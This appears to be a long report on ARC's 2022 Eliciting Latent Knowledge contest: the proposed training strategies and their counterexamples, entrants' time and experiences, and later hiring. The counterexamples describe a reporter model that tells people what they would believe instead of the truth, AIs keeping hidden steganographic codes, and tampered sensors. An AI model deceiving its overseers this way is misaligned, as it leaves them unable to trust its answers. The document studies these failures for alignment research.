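| Penalize a reporter for reading too many of the predictor's internal values | The direct translator needs only the few values that settle the question, while the simulator must reconstruct the footage | Sometimes fewer values are enough to tell what a person will believe than to tell what is true |
| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it | Compression removes the details needed to guess what a person will believe | The compressor simulates the person itself and stores only that person's conclusions |
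| Change the predictor's state until the reporter's answer changes, rerun the later steps, and have people check the other answers | Only an honest reporter's answers will still fit together | The reporter watches for changes to one spot, reads any change there as a description of the imagined situation, and says what a person would say about it |
| Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors | The reporter starts honest, and each small update keeps it honest | A stronger predictor starts to use a completely new way of predicting, and adding a simulator for it is easier than adding a translator |
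| Let the predictor hand some of its work to an AI that reasons in human terms | The predictor gets useful help only if it describes the situation honestly | The predictor describes a made-up world in which a computer in the corner is running whatever calculation it needs done |

Entrants who wanted to limit what the reporter reads had two ways to avoid the counterexample in the first row, and ARC answered both. The first was to fix in advance which values the reporter may use for each question. But a predictor that keeps a running list of claims might store a given fact anywhere, depending on what it noticed first, so even an honest reporter wouldn't know where to look. The second was to show many reporters different random selections of values, hoping that some would be enough for translation but not for simulation. But if simulators need far fewer values than translators, almost any selection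 big enough for the translator will also be enough for the simulator.

ARC considered some of these replies weaker than others. It wrote that its counterexample to compression might not be computationally feasible, and that compression seemed to make things harder for a dishonest reporter. Entrants could learn from this that a proposal could be worth thinking about even if ARC had a counterexample to it.

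### Proposals that fell to familiar objections

The published counterexamples did not teach everyone what ARC hoped, since many entries failed for reasons that ARC had already explained. ARC's post describes "many proposals" that used AI assistants to help people label the training data, or used debates between AIs to expose a misleading reporter. The report had already dealt with this approach. The human simulator ARC described imitates people who already have as much help from AI as the budget allows, so adding an assistant only changes which person the reporter imitates. Entrants who proposed assistants had probably misunderstood what "human" meant in the problem.

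Other proposals added sensors, made them harder to tamper with, or placed them at random, although ARC had said before the contest that it was interested in cases where nobody can prevent tampering. Some suggested training many reporters and keeping those that agree. That can help only if some of the reporters are honest to begin with. If training favors certain human simulators, selecting for agreement will tend to favor them again.

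A few failed proposals were more instructive. Some entrants wanted to reward answers that help a person predict future footage. ARC pointed out that a human simulator would do better at this than an honest reporter, because it already has access to the future footage and can describe a world that works as the person expects and leads them to the right prediction. Other entrants proposed hiding parts of the input at random, hoping to make it harder for the simulator to guess what a person had seen. ARC replied that the simulator could make its best guess and still need less computation than an honest reporter, which has to translate the AI's knowledge into human terms.

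Another suggestion was to train in simulated worlds, where the programmers know the true answers. ARC doubted that anyone could build enough realistic simulations. If the training mixed simulated worlds with the real one, the reporter might translate honestly only in the simulations.

The 24 honorable mentions also show that even some of the better entrants missed an objection they could have found. This doesn't prove that they failed to learn. Some may have read ARC's list and misjudged whether their idea escaped it, which is easy to do with such an abstract argument, and others may never have finished the report. ARC published no drafts that would show whether people stopped making a mistake after reading about it.

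The discussion under the results post offers better evidence of learning, though only from the people who chose to take part. Two entrants had begun looking for the breaker's reply to their own proposals without waiting for ARC. One recognized that their proposal closely resembled the family about helping another AI. It passed messages along a chain of reporters, as in a game of telephone, to make hidden codes hard to maintain. They identified steganography as the likely flaw and asked whether they had missed something else. The other entrant proposed that several AIs read one another's notes, and predicted that the AIs would eventually settle on a shared code.

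### Two entrants who argued back

The anonymous prize-winner "P" returned after the results to defend a different proposal, their fifth, which had earned only an honorable mention. P wanted to reverse the usual direction. Instead of training a model to go from the predictor's state to an answer, one would train it to go from a question and answer to a likely predictor state, with a penalty on complexity. To answer a new question, one would then use Bayes' rule. With *Q* for the question, *A* for a possible answer and *z* for the predictor's state,

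*P*(*A* | *Q*, *z*) ∝ *P*(*A* | *Q*) × *P*(*z* | *Q*, *A*).

The last factor is how likely the observed state would be if that answer were true. Suppose "yes, the diamond is there" starts at 90 percent and "no" at 10 percent, but the state is 1,000 times as likely given "no". The odds in favor of "no" are then 0.1 × 1,000 to 0.9, or about 111 to 1. P expected the difference in likelihood to be this large in practice, so the starting probabilities would hardly matter.

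P's argument was that the complexity penalty would favor honesty. An honest model can turn the word "diamond" directly into the predictor's representation of a diamond, while a dishonest model would have to list all the situations in which a person would say "diamond", which takes extra work.

ARC replied that it had grouped the proposal with ones that reward answers for helping another AI, which steganography defeats. P objected that a secret code would gain the model nothing, because training rewards it for matching how often states really occur, and a code would make the match worse. ARC then admitted it had misremembered the proposal and might have misunderstood it. It wrote out its reading step by step, explained how that version would fail, and asked for a more exact description. Several messages later, ARC realized it had been looking at P's second submission while P was defending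 the fifth.

Once ARC and P were discussing the same idea, ARC agreed that it looked more promising than the versions that steganography can defeat, then sketched a new counterexample. The training data contains no hidden tampering, so the model learns to treat the given answer as correct. When it generates a state in which somebody has clearly faked the footage, it stops doing so, and "yes" then fits a stolen diamond about as well as "no". ARC thought something like this would work, but it had not yet described the counterexample formally, and it found P's proposal somewhat harder to break than the downstream penalty in its own report.

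The entrant and ARC both learned from this exchange, but it also casts some doubt on the judging. ARC had to develop its reply during the discussion, and a proposal that needed a new counterexample was supposed to earn at least $5,000. The confusion in the thread doesn't prove that anyone misread the entry when awarding the honorable mention. P could challenge the classification because ARC had published its reasons.

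In another exchange, an entrant proposed training many reporters, testing them on inputs too complicated for people to label, and picking out the unusual ones. The entrant reasoned that direct translators should be rarer than human simulators, so the outliers were more likely to be honest. ARC replied that it would practically declare victory if a person could look at two reporters and tell which was the direct translator, but that the proposal had to explain how. Another commenter added that anyone with a precise test could use it as a regularizer during training. Someone else saw an advantage in testing only after training, since a test used during training might reward the reporter for fooling it.

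ARC mainly objected that human simulators don't all behave alike outside the training data. There are exponentially many ways to modify one, and each modified version may be more common than the direct translator. If 1,000 of these versions each appeared ten times as often as the translator, almost every unusual group of reporters would consist of modified simulators.

The entrant accepted this and worked out the consequence: any single clue about honest reporters would provide very little evidence against so many wrong candidates. They called their idea an "interesting dead end", but also concluded that no approach could work, even with a regularizer, unless it built in some assumption about the model's structure. ARC had argued only that being unusual is not a sign of honesty. The entrant had understood the counterexample well but applied it too widely, which is a risk when people learn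 a subject mainly from reasons why approaches fail.

### Does the worst-case standard teach the wrong lesson?

One contest entrant later objected more broadly to rejecting every proposal that had a single counterexample. They found it more natural to rank proposals by how much each reduces the chance of a misaligned AI. They wanted ARC to discuss cases of medium difficulty, and to say what it would do if very capable AI were two years away and no solution existed for the worst case. On this view, the contest taught newcomers to discard methods that could help in most of the situations they are likely to face.

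Another commenter thought the standard also excluded the most promising research. Training data always fits many models, and in their view only an assumption about the model's structure can determine which one training will produce. A method that must work for every possible model can't make such an assumption. In the same discussion, Xu put the chance of a full worst-case solution at perhaps one in three, and said ARC would probably not relax the problem until it found a fundamental reason it couldn't be solved.

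In the dispute over scrambled simulators, ARC had mentioned indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic method that scrambles a program so thoroughly that its workings reveal essentially nothing useful. A commenter replied that the method required an absurd amount of computation. In one 2017 test, scrambling a trivial function of 32 yes-or-no inputs took 23.5 minutes and produced an 11.6-gigabyte program. ARC answered that scrambling should multiply the computation required by some fixed factor, while the gap between simulating and translating can be as large as the breaker likes. It also thought much simpler scrambling would be enough to defeat the actual proposals.

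The commenter accepted that the counterexample was sufficient under the contest's rules but still believed that, in practice, the AI inspecting the reporter would win. Both sides could be right, since a method that failed under the rules might still be worth trying.

Karnofsky defended the standard in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* mainly for the feedback it provides. He worried that people working on alignment theory could spend years on "fake progress", since they have no reliable way to tell whether an insight matters. If one plausible failure is enough to reject an idea, researchers can work through many ideas quickly and can expect to produce a concrete proposal or counterexample every day. The standard also made the contestants' task manageable, because they only had to add one step to an exchange of proposals and counterexamples, with several examples to copy. ARC had defended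 the standard in its own research on similar grounds.

This defense is fairly strong for a contest lasting about six weeks. In January 2022, there was no accepted way to measure whether an entrant's regularizer would reduce the chance of deception by 2 percent or 10 percent. But ARC could point out that a robber who rigs the camera first would defeat it, and the entrant could check that argument themselves. The defense is weaker for choosing which research to pursue, since two proposals can both fail in the worst case while one works far more often.

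ARC was also less strict in awarding prizes than its standard implied. Every winning proposal failed in some imagined world, and ARC paid according to how much more the breaker had to assume to make the proposal fail. ARC qualified its written explanations too. After describing how a compressor could cheat by simulating a person, it added that it expected the best compressor in practice to behave like a direct translator in some places and a human simulator in others.

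## What entrants said they spent and learned

When Karnofsky urged people to enter in January 2022, he asked anyone who tried ELK to say how much time they spent and how far they got. One reader, Josh Jacobson, couldn't tell whether entering would take hours, days or weeks, and hoped people would describe their backgrounds too. Six people, including Karnofsky, gave some figure for their time in the comments on *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*.

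The six are a small and unusual group. The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals, perhaps from about 160 people, and published no survey of them. At least three of the six had discussed alignment or their own proposals with Christiano, and only Karnofsky clearly had entries judged. All the figures except Karnofsky's final total date from before the contest closed, so people weren't yet looking back on the contest from a career in alignment or after deciding to leave the field.

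| Person | Background | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holden Karnofsky | Almost no formal technical education, but many conversations about AI safety | 20–30 hours | Proposals judged worth $15,000 |
| Ajeya Cotra | Computer science degree, coauthor of the ELK report | About 20 hours (a guess, had she started with the finished report) | Even chance of $5,000, by her own estimate |
| Rohin Shah | Extensive background in machine learning and alignment | About 6 hours | A rough proposal and a counterexample to it |
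| Ben West | Manager with some machine learning experience but none in technical safety research | 4 or 5 days | A strategy that escaped some of the report's replies but not a close variant |
| Chris Maloof | Software engineer for about 15 years, with almost no machine learning at work | 8 hours spent, about 20 planned | None reported |
| hrosspet | Machine learning engineer for about 7 years | 2 hours | Two strategies, which they hesitated to submit |

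Karnofsky's case is the best documented. By January 7 he had spent 10 to 15 hours reading the report, thinking about counterexamples while walking, and writing one batch of rough ideas, on which ARC gave him feedback. He wrote then that he didn't think he was clearly on track for a prize. ARC's first round covered only entries submitted before January 14, so he must have submitted the proposals that won $15,000 within about a week. He later estimated that they had taken another 10 to 15 hours.

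He had never written machine learning code or read a textbook on the subject, so his result is encouraging for people without technical training. But he had talked at length with Christiano about AI safety and had questioned the report's authors about a draft, and few newcomers could do either. He didn't think his proposals advanced alignment much, but he thought he had met his goal of understanding the report "well enough to nitpick it".

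Cotra's figure is a guess about what would have happened if she had begun with the finished report. She expected to need about 10 hours of reading and asking questions to find the beginnings of an idea, then another 10 to turn it into a training strategy with a counterexample. She put her chance of winning $5,000 after that at about 50 percent, so the expected payment was

½ × $5,000 ÷ 20 hours = $125 an hour.

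Cotra thought the chance of a larger prize made the expected rate significantly better than this. But she had spent about 100 hours helping to write the report, so she may have found it hard to judge how long a stranger would take to understand it.

Entrants as a whole probably earned less. If 160 people each spent 20 hours, the total was 3,200 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work for one person. ARC's $274,000 in awards would come to about $86 an hour on average, though most entrants would have received nothing. Nobody knows the real average time spent, and people who sent in a quick idea may have spent far less than 20 hours.

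Entrants spent much of their time understanding the problem. Karnofsky had warned that most people would spend over half their time working out the rules. Shah took about five hours to become very familiar with the report, then one hour to produce a proposal and counterexample, which Christiano helped clarify. Shah felt he had used his technical background a good deal for the reading and the counterexample, but not much for the proposal. That fits Karnofsky's view that people new to alignment could contribute, although an expert may not notice how much their experience helps.

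### How to read the hours

Mark Xu, who worked at ARC and helped run the contest, said in the same discussion that he would consider someone a "pretty good fit" for alignment research if they came up with a decent proposal after about 30 hours. He had in mind a person with a fairly technical background, such as a degree in mathematics or computer science, who had not really engaged with alignment before. He allowed 10 hours for engaging with the report, 10 for thinking about it and clearing up confusions, and 10 for trying to come up with a proposal.

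Xu estimated that someone who had already thought about alignment a lot would need 2 to 8 hours to come up with a decent proposal. He expected many existing alignment researchers to need less than one. Shah's hour roughly matches this if his reading time isn't counted. Karnofsky's total falls within the 30 hours given for a newcomer, but that estimate doesn't really apply to him because it assumed a technical degree, which he lacked, and no contact with the field, which he had. The estimates are also imprecise, since Xu didn't define a decent proposal and added "whatever that means" after "pretty good fit".

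Xu said that producing a proposal in the stated time suggests someone might be a good researcher, but warned that failing to do so doesn't rule it out.

Suppose, for example, that 10 out of 100 entrants would make good alignment researchers, and that 4 of those 10 produce a decent proposal in time, as do 2 of the other 90. Of the 6 people who succeed, 4 would make good researchers, so success raises the estimated chance that an entrant would make a good researcher from 10 percent to 67 percent. Of the 94 who fail, 6 would make good researchers, so failure lowers the estimate only to about 6 percent. Failure would be much more informative if 9 of the 10 good researchers finished in time, because then only 1 of the 89 people who failed would be a good researcher, but Xu warned against assuming that so many would finish.

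A capable person might be slow for many reasons. They might be better at experiments than at inventing worst cases, or have only an hour a day after work. They might also have misunderstood one part of a long report and spent a week on an idea that ARC had already ruled out.

This kind of test suited ARC, which had only one or two vacancies to fill. It was less useful to entrants, because someone who spent 30 hours without producing a proposal still had little idea whether to give up on alignment research.

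### Doubts and dead ends

hrosspet nearly didn't try to find out. They had thought of two strategies after two hours of reading and skimming, and the strategies seemed so easy to come up with that they suspected they had misunderstood the problem. They didn't want to waste ARC's time. Another reader, then Cotra and Xu, told them that ARC would like to hear the ideas. This is just the sort of person ARC feared losing, an experienced engineer who doubted that their ideas were worth sending. They didn't say in the thread whether the encouragement worked.

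ARC's promise to answer "dumb" questions was most useful to people who already knew what they wanted to ask. Karnofsky's post had made a reader called Jeremy feel able to contribute to alignment for the first time, but ARC's list of counterexamples contained so many unfamiliar terms that asking about them all began to seem overwhelming. Jeremy couldn't tell whether this was a sign of being a poor fit or a reason to work harder, and proposed a Zoom class lasting a couple of hours. Someone replied suggesting a Slack group, a Discord server and a paid tutor.

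Maloof found the report easier to follow. Remembering some of a course taken 20 years earlier, Maloof understood the first part easily and much of the rest with difficulty. Maloof planned to take a day off to work on ELK and doubted that this would be enough to find a new idea, but thought that refreshing some knowledge of machine learning would be worthwhile either way.

Other people reported similar gains without a prize. One commenter on the Alignment Research Center's first-round results described following one apparently hopeless idea after another, but picking up a few basics of modern machine learning along the way. They weren't sure whether their lack of progress reflected on their "fitness for the field", which is the uncertainty Xu warned about.

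One entrant who didn't win posted their proposal afterward in case it gave someone else an idea. The proposal was to train a human simulator on purpose and then penalize the real reporter for using a similar amount of computation. Another commenter thought they could attempt easier versions of ELK but that ARC's version was too much to take on at once. These accounts are all good-humored, but people who felt foolish or resentful were probably less likely to post under the organizer's announcement.

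By contrast, the award recipient who had been on LessWrong for only a month wrote that the prize made them want to try harder at ELK. ARC had hoped for that effect, but a single comment written just after hearing about the money can't show how long it lasted.

### A week off work

West's account is unusually useful because he announced his plan and then reported back. He was a manager at the Centre for Effective Altruism, a nonprofit that supports a movement of people trying to do the most good they can. On January 6 he wrote that he would take the week of January 23 off work to try ELK.

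West came up with a strategy that handled the report's replies to earlier regularizers, but a very similar reply defeated it. That put it close to the line between a $5,000 prize and an honorable mention, which ARC found hard to draw, but he didn't say whether he submitted it. Cotra's estimate implied that she would need about 40 hours for each prize. West considered himself much less qualified, so he had given himself about a one-in-three chance of getting even this far. He was fairly happy with the result, but didn't think it had brought humanity noticeably closer to solving alignment.

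The week was also meant to show him what it is like to be a junior safety researcher. He thought he had learned most of this within three days and wasn't sure that the last day or two had been worth it. If others learned at a similar rate, the contest was a fairly quick way to sample the work, at least compared with a degree or a change of job.

West came away more optimistic that people could solve alignment, partly because he had recently been reading the much gloomier arguments of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Another reader of the ELK report concluded from its unworkable strategies and a pessimistic forum post that nobody knew what to do, and that they should try to solve alignment themselves. Either reaction could bring someone into the field.

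A community builder, quite possibly West, spent a week on ELK and later asked whether it had made them better at community building. One person guessed that it had helped a little, as small things add up over several years. The same person thought it would have been better to spend half the week on ELK and the other half asking people whether ELK helps anything and what makes someone likely to do well at it.

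### Retreats and lunches in Berkeley

The contest was also a social event for people living near ARC. One entrant, who had moved to Berkeley shortly before it to learn about AI safety and later wrote a long review of the ELK report, recalled that ELK was one of the main topics of conversation there in January and February 2022. People discussed their training strategies over lunch and dinner and held weekend retreats about the problem, separate from the week that ARC later arranged for prize-winners. Many junior researchers used ELK as their first chance to find out whether theoretical alignment work suited them.

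The reviewer thought they got most of the report's value from seeing the builder-breaker method used. Having to explain why a strategy might produce a human simulator made the difficulty of alignment clearer to them than reading about it would have. Working on the same problem as other newcomers also gave them a shared vocabulary and helped them meet people to work with.

This was one person's experience in the city where ARC was based. Someone working alone in another country would have had the report and ARC's emails, but not the lunches. The reviewer was also still following alignment closely enough to review a technical report months later, while entrants who lost interest had little reason to write about the prize.

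The reviewer guessed that at least 100 people had engaged with ELK and that 500 or more was quite plausible. The lower figure looks too cautious, given that perhaps 160 people entered. A total of 500 would mean that about three people engaged with the problem for each one who entered, which seems reasonable for a report that people were discussing over meals. If so, ARC's count of proposals would leave out most of the people the contest reached and whatever they learned.

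One of those people was Tamera Lanham, a friend of the reviewer from Philadelphia. When they met, Lanham doubted that alignment research was worthwhile. She expected AI companies to have strong economic reasons to solve the problem themselves, and thought it was very hard to do useful work on systems that didn't exist yet. In January 2022 the reviewer asked her to come to Berkeley to work on ELK. She came, got to know people in AI safety, and then moved there to improve her technical skills.

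Lanham, whose degree was in biochemistry, then became a research resident at the AI company Anthropic. According to Forethought's *Tamera Lanham*, she worked on Anthropic's alignment team, where she studied chain-of-thought faithfulness, meaning whether the reasoning an AI writes out reflects how it reaches its answer. She later became a visiting scholar at Forethought.

The reviewer's best guess was that the trip sped up Lanham's career considerably, though they couldn't say when she would otherwise have come to Berkeley. Other things also helped. She thought of the idea behind her later research while applying to SERI MATS, a training program for alignment researchers. ELK gave a friend a reason to invite her at the right moment, and she then met people who could help her continue. The prizes may have added to the excitement that made the invitation attractive, but the trip could have helped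 her even if ARC never read or judged an entry of hers, so contest records would be unlikely to show an effect like this.

### Complaints about the report

The reviewer who objected to the worst-case standard also said that one of the most common complaints about the report was that it was long and dense. They suggested a glossary, clearer figure labels and more real-world examples. Entrants spent so much of their time reading that a clearer report might have saved many of them several hours each. Another reader thought the report too important to overlook but gave up after the first few pages. They recommended starting with Christiano's essay on his research methodology, which explains how he arrived at the problem.

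The reviewer compared the report to a paper without an introduction or discussion section. They had heard people ask whether solving ELK would solve all of alignment, and how anyone could have built such a capable predictor without it overpowering humanity first. Others wondered whether the reporter would also have to be superintelligent, and so need to be aligned itself. Christiano later answered some of these questions in comments. The reviewer accepted that ARC might reasonably have decided a fuller explanation wasn't worth the time, but thought the lack of one mattered because ELK had strongly influenced how a new group of researchers thought about alignment. An entrant could become good at finding counterexamples without knowing how a solution would be used.

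They also had some sympathy for the argument that ELK reduced independent thinking. ARC's results offer some support for this, since more than half of the listings for prize-winning proposals used some version of rewarding answers that help another AI. People who compare ideas over dinner may well end up with similar entries, but ARC's advice had also steered everyone toward the same kinds of strategy, so the conversations may not be the cause. Another reviewer saw ELK's focusing so much attention on one problem at the same time as a strength, and thought the report was among the most important of 2021 for the growth of the AI safety community. This seems right for recruiting, because newcomers find it easier to meet and help one another when they are all working on the same problem, but research suffers if 20 people spend a month finding the same idea.

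Technically trained people could also be unsure how to work on ELK. In *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a physicist who spent two weeks at ARC recalls that they had known its approach only through ELK. The problem made sense to them philosophically, but they struggled to see what experiments to run on existing AI models. In 2022 they had instead followed mechanistic interpretability, which studies how a trained model produces its answers and seemed more concrete to them. Another physicist, whom they had met at a workshop, eventually invited them to ARC.

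## Whom ARC hired after the contest

Mike Winer, the physicist who made that invitation, is now one of the five full-time researchers listed on the Alignment Research Center (ARC) website. All of them except Christiano joined after the contest, and one, Jacob Hilton, won a prize in it. The contest's success as the search for staff that Karnofsky described depends largely on how ARC came to hire Hilton.

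### Three ways in

ARC's search for one or two new researchers overlapped with the contest. ARC planned to begin reviewing job applications on January 3, 2022, and invited internship applications the same day. People who liked the ELK report could therefore enter the contest, apply for a job, or apply for an internship that month.

ARC first said that applicants for the research job would have a series of interviews, each lasting one or two hours, and a paid day of sample work. It later replaced these with a single remote interview and a day on site. ARC said its internships lasted one to three months, paid $15,000 a month and suited undergraduates, graduate students and people considering a change of career. After the round closed, ARC still accepted applications for research jobs but warned that replies might take longer.

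This overlap makes it hard to credit any hire to the contest. Because ARC counted ideas about ELK in an applicant's favor, someone could use the same ideas to enter the contest, apply for a job and ask about an internship, all in the same week. A prize-winner might have joined through an ordinary application, and someone who never entered might have applied because they had read about the contest.

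### Who joined the theory team

ARC hasn't published a history of its hiring, but its job advertisements, its staff list, and what researchers have written about themselves show roughly when five people joined its theoretical work.

| Researcher | When they joined | Contest result | Known route to ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eric Neyman | Intern in 2022, permanent later | Not a named winner | Internship during a doctorate in theoretical computer science |
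| Jacob Hilton | Permanent by June 2023 | $10,000 alone and $5,000 with Holly Mandel | Previously worked at OpenAI |
| Victor Lecomte | Permanent after June 2023 | Not a named winner | Unknown |
| Wilson Wu | Permanent after June 2023 | Not a named winner | Unknown |
| Mike Winer | Affiliated by 2025, full-time later | Not a named winner | Affiliation while a physics postdoc |

In June 2023, the Alignment Research Center's *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers* named Christiano, Mark Xu and Hilton as the theory team's only permanent members. About 18 months after advertising for one or two researchers, ARC had added one permanent theorist, Hilton, who had won two prizes. This is the best evidence that the contest helped ARC to hire.

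The later hires are much weaker evidence that the contest helped ARC recruit. ARC did not name any of the other four as winners, though one could be the anonymous winner "P", and any of them may have entered without winning a full prize. ARC has also had up to four temporary researchers at a time, some of whom may have entered the contest.

Neyman's route to ARC is the clearest. He was a doctoral student at Columbia University and writes that he "first interned in 2022" at ARC. ARC had advertised internships for that summer and was open to graduate students, so he probably came through that call. He then wrote a paper with Christiano and Xu. His internship brought ARC a collaborator in the same year as the contest, and there is no sign that a prize was involved. Neyman was still writing about ARC's progress in November 2025, though neither he nor Xu is on the current staff list.

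Winer came to ARC from another field. When he invited the visitor in 2025, he was a postdoctoral researcher at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and was officially affiliated with ARC. The visitor said they had met at a workshop on AI and physics and discovered that they had acquaintances in common. At least by then, ARC was finding potential colleagues through its researchers' contacts.

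### Jacob Hilton

Hilton has a doctorate in set theory and worked at OpenAI on training models with human feedback, on how performance changes with scale, and on interpreting models' internal workings, according to *Jacob Hilton*, a biography from MATS, a training program for alignment researchers. He was probably still at OpenAI during the contest. With this background, he was not the hesitant outsider whom Karnofsky feared ARC would miss.

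Hilton won both of his awards in the first round, so he must have submitted the winning proposals before January 14. ARC lists him among those who proposed penalizing a reporter for depending on too many parts of the predictor. On January 17, he published a post proposing work on truthful language models as a warm-up for aligning more advanced AI, so he was already thinking about how to get honest answers from AI when he entered. That summer he published a deep learning curriculum for people who wanted to work on aligning language models.

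ARC's founder, Christiano, probably also knew Hilton, or at least his work, before either read a contest entry. Christiano ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI before starting ARC, and Hilton's work there on human feedback was close to that team's subject. Christiano could therefore have approached Hilton about a job without holding the contest.

The contest may still have helped. Hilton's OpenAI work involved training models and measuring the results, while ARC worked with pen and paper. His proposals showed Christiano and Xu how he handled their kind of problem, and writing them gave him a few days' experience of that work, which he may have found he preferred. But he might have joined ARC without the contest, because someone with his training was likely both to win a prize and to interest ARC.

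How much the contest changed Hilton's chance of joining makes a large difference to its cost as a hiring method. Suppose it raised that chance by 25 percentage points, and that ARC gained no other staff from it. The prize money per additional hire would then be

$274,000 ÷ 0.25 ≈ $1.1 million.

If the contest raised his chance by 75 percentage points, the figure would be about $365,000, within the range ARC advertised for one year's salary. Neither figure includes the judges' time. ARC also hoped to teach people and learn about ELK, so it is harsh to count the whole cost as a hiring expense.

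Even a modest effect on Hilton's decision to join ARC is more valuable because he went on to run the organization. He published an overview of ARC's research in October 2024 and later became its executive director. Christiano, who had meanwhile worked on AI safety for the US government, has since returned to that position, and Hilton is now vice president of research. If the contest did bring Hilton to ARC, counting him as one hire understates the contest's value.

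### Beth Barnes and the evaluations team

Beth Barnes, another prize-winner, also worked at ARC after the contest, but outside its theory team. She and Nate Thomas had won a prize for proposing to train a sequence of reporters for successively stronger predictors. By September 2022 she was running most of an ARC project that tested existing AI models for dangerous abilities. ARC said that she reported to Christiano and that Karnofsky also advised her.

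Her team built a web interface for generating sequences of harmful actions from models such as OpenAI's text-davinci-002. The team found that the models had some surprising abilities that could help them gain power, but also limitations that prevented them from succeeding. One aim was to create measures that AI companies could use in commitments, such as a promise not to train a larger model until their alignment methods reached a stated level. This work required interacting with real systems, whereas an ELK entrant could win without running a model.

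The project became known as ARC Evals and later separated from ARC to become METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR's page *Paul Christiano* confirms that ARC incubated it. Nothing in ARC's or METR's accounts of the project connects METR to the prize, although Barnes was a contest winner. *ELK prize results* came out only six months before the project advertised for staff, and Barnes may have begun working with ARC before then.

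She had also worked at OpenAI, according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post about agreements that restricted what former employees could say about the company. Both prize-winners known to have joined ARC had therefore worked at OpenAI, as had Christiano. They are poor examples of the contest finding strangers, because ARC had other ways to find them. The contest may still have brought them back into contact with Christiano or encouraged them to work with him.

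The evaluations team's recruiting doesn't suggest that it relied on the contest either. In September 2022 the Alignment Research Center advertised for a technical researcher and a web engineer, was still hiring contractors to interact with models, and thought it might take fellows from SERI MATS.

### What ARC has written about the contest and hiring

Christiano and Xu did not mention hiring when they announced the final results. They were "quite happy to see so many people engaging with ELK" and surprised by the number and quality of the submissions. They may have been pleased to find good job candidates, or just pleased that people had read a long report.

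Xu came closer to discussing recruitment during the contest, when he estimated how quickly a promising researcher would produce a decent proposal. His estimate shows that he saw entries as evidence of talent, but not that ARC hired anyone because of one. ARC's 2023 advertisement and its later ones don't mention the contest or invite former entrants to apply. Christiano, Xu and Hilton don't say in any of these documents that the contest led to a hire. They may have discussed this elsewhere, and employers often don't explain publicly how they found someone. Still, ARC didn't mention such a hire when it next advertised for theorists, which would have been an obvious place to do so.

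In 2023, ARC offered separate prizes for some matrix completion problems, which it described as unusually self-contained and well-posed, and so "more appropriate for prizes". ELK was much less well defined, which made entries harder to judge consistently. That did not necessarily make it a bad recruiting tool, since a loosely defined problem lets an employer see what candidates choose to try.

### From counterexamples to mathematics

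The contest was a realistic sample of the job that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) advertised in early 2022, probably more so than an ordinary interview. ARC wrote on the EA Forum that it thought of many possible algorithms and could "virtually always" rule one out without an experiment. A contest entrant did much the same for one algorithm.

By June 2023, ARC had turned to a mathematical approach to explaining what neural networks do, and it put more weight than in the previous hiring round on strong backgrounds in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science. Applicants now took a three-hour test of mathematics and computer science puzzles at home, then had a half-hour phone call and a day on site. ARC was still open to people with no research record.

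This was a change of emphasis, because the 2022 advertisement had also welcomed people who could prove theorems or formalize concepts and who knew a lot of mathematics. The contest covered only part of that list, rewarding inventiveness and the ability to find faults in one's own ideas. Many entries also required some feel for probability or for how much computation a task takes, and ARC said in 2023 that both subjects often came up in its work. But entrants didn't have to prove theorems and could win with an argument in words.

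One problem ARC suggested to applicants in 2023 was to repair a method called cumulant propagation. Cumulants are numbers that describe a probability distribution, beginning with its mean and variance, and the method estimates how they change as random inputs pass through a calculation. This work requires mathematical skill, which a person could have without being good at inventing ways for a robber to fool cameras, or the reverse. The 2025 visitor had found ELK hard to work on but enjoyed the small research projects that ARC chose to suit a background in statistical physics. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* describes the daily work as arguing at a whiteboard about hard combinatorics problems.

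Hilton's doctorate in set theory would have made him a strong candidate at ARC in 2023, and his prizes showed that he could also do the less formal work of 2022. So his success doesn't show how well a typical winner without advanced mathematics would have done there a year later.

The new research was also harder to explain to potential applicants. One reader of the 2023 hiring advertisement considered a recent ARC paper on mathematical estimation to be ARC's main case for this kind of work, but didn't find in it a convincing reason to drop their current projects and join. ARC called this view reasonable and hoped to write a better explanation. The ELK report also had critics, but its story of a diamond and a hacked camera gave newcomers a reason to care about the problem before they reached the difficult parts.

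ARC did not think its test could replace trying applicants out on research. It told a prospective applicant that the questions were generally easier than those in mathematical olympiads, and that it cared more about research ability than about solving self-contained puzzles under time pressure. It also considered previous research, though it admitted that assessing research ability is "unfortunately very hard".

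ARC chose to work with people before hiring them. In 2023, it offered visiting positions of one to three months and expected to invite about half of the visitors to stay full-time. It repeated that estimate in *Researcher*, a job advertisement for people who could start by the end of 2026. Visits now typically last ten weeks, and ARC reports that most of its team members joined this way. It sets much higher requirements for anyone who wants a permanent job without visiting first.

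A ten-week visit at 40 hours a week gives ARC about 400 hours to judge a researcher, compared with the 30 hours that Xu imagined a newcomer spending on ELK. ARC still expects to turn away about half of its visitors, though most presumably did well enough in the earlier stages to be invited. A contest entry could help ARC decide whom to interview or invite for a trial, but it was far too small a sample to decide whom to hire.

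## Where the awardees worked before and after

Hilton and Barnes are the only prize-winners known to have worked at ARC after the contest. If the prize brought anyone else into alignment, other employers benefited. The winners' careers are also evidence about whether the contest was an event for newcomers, as is commonly believed. Karnofsky encouraged that belief in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* by calling ELK a game and telling readers they needed little background to play it.

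The Alignment Research Center's two lists of winners together contain 34 names. This section excludes Karnofsky, who was ineligible, and "P", who is anonymous, leaving a cohort of 32. There is some evidence of what 14 of them did before or after the contest. Searches for Victoria Krakovna and Kevin Wang found nothing reliable, and the other 16 remain untraced. Any share for the whole cohort can therefore only be given as a range.

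### From number theory to Anthropic

Sam Marks won $20,000, the largest prize of the first round, while a doctoral student in mathematics at Harvard. He studied p-adic Hodge theory, a part of number theory, and received his degree in May 2023. His winning idea was to penalize a reporter whose answers change sharply when the world changes slightly. This is close to requiring the reporter to be a continuous function, so a mathematician could plausibly have thought of it without having trained a model.

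In April 2022, Marks published a post arguing that people who are very optimistic about ELK should also be optimistic about outer alignment, the problem of giving an AI a training goal that matches what people want. He then joined the summer cohort of MATS, a training program for alignment researchers. According to MATS's *Sam Marks*, this cohort was MATS's first full-scale program. It had 31 fellows and 7 mentors, and ran for five weeks online and eight in Berkeley.

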